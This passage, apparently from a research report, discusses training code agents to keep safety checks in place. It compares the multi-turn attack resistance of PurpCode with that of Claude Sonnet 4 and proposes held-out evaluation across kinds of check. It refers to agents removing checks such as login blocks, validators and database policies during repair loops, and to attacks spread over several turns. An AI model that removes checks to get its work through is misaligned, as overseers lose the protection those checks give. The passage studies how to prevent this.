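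A model trained to keep checks in one setting may not keep them in another. PurpCode, which was trained only on single exchanges, resisted 87.8 per cent of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 95.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. PurpCode's developers suggest that the single-turn training may explain the weakness. A repair loop also runs over many turns, and a check may refuse a request only after the agent has read files and tried other edits. Training to keep checks should therefore take place inside such a loop. The developer could train on blocked logins and validators, for example, and then test on database policies. If removals fall only for the kinds of check in the training set, the model has learned to keep those kinds without learning to consider what a check is for.
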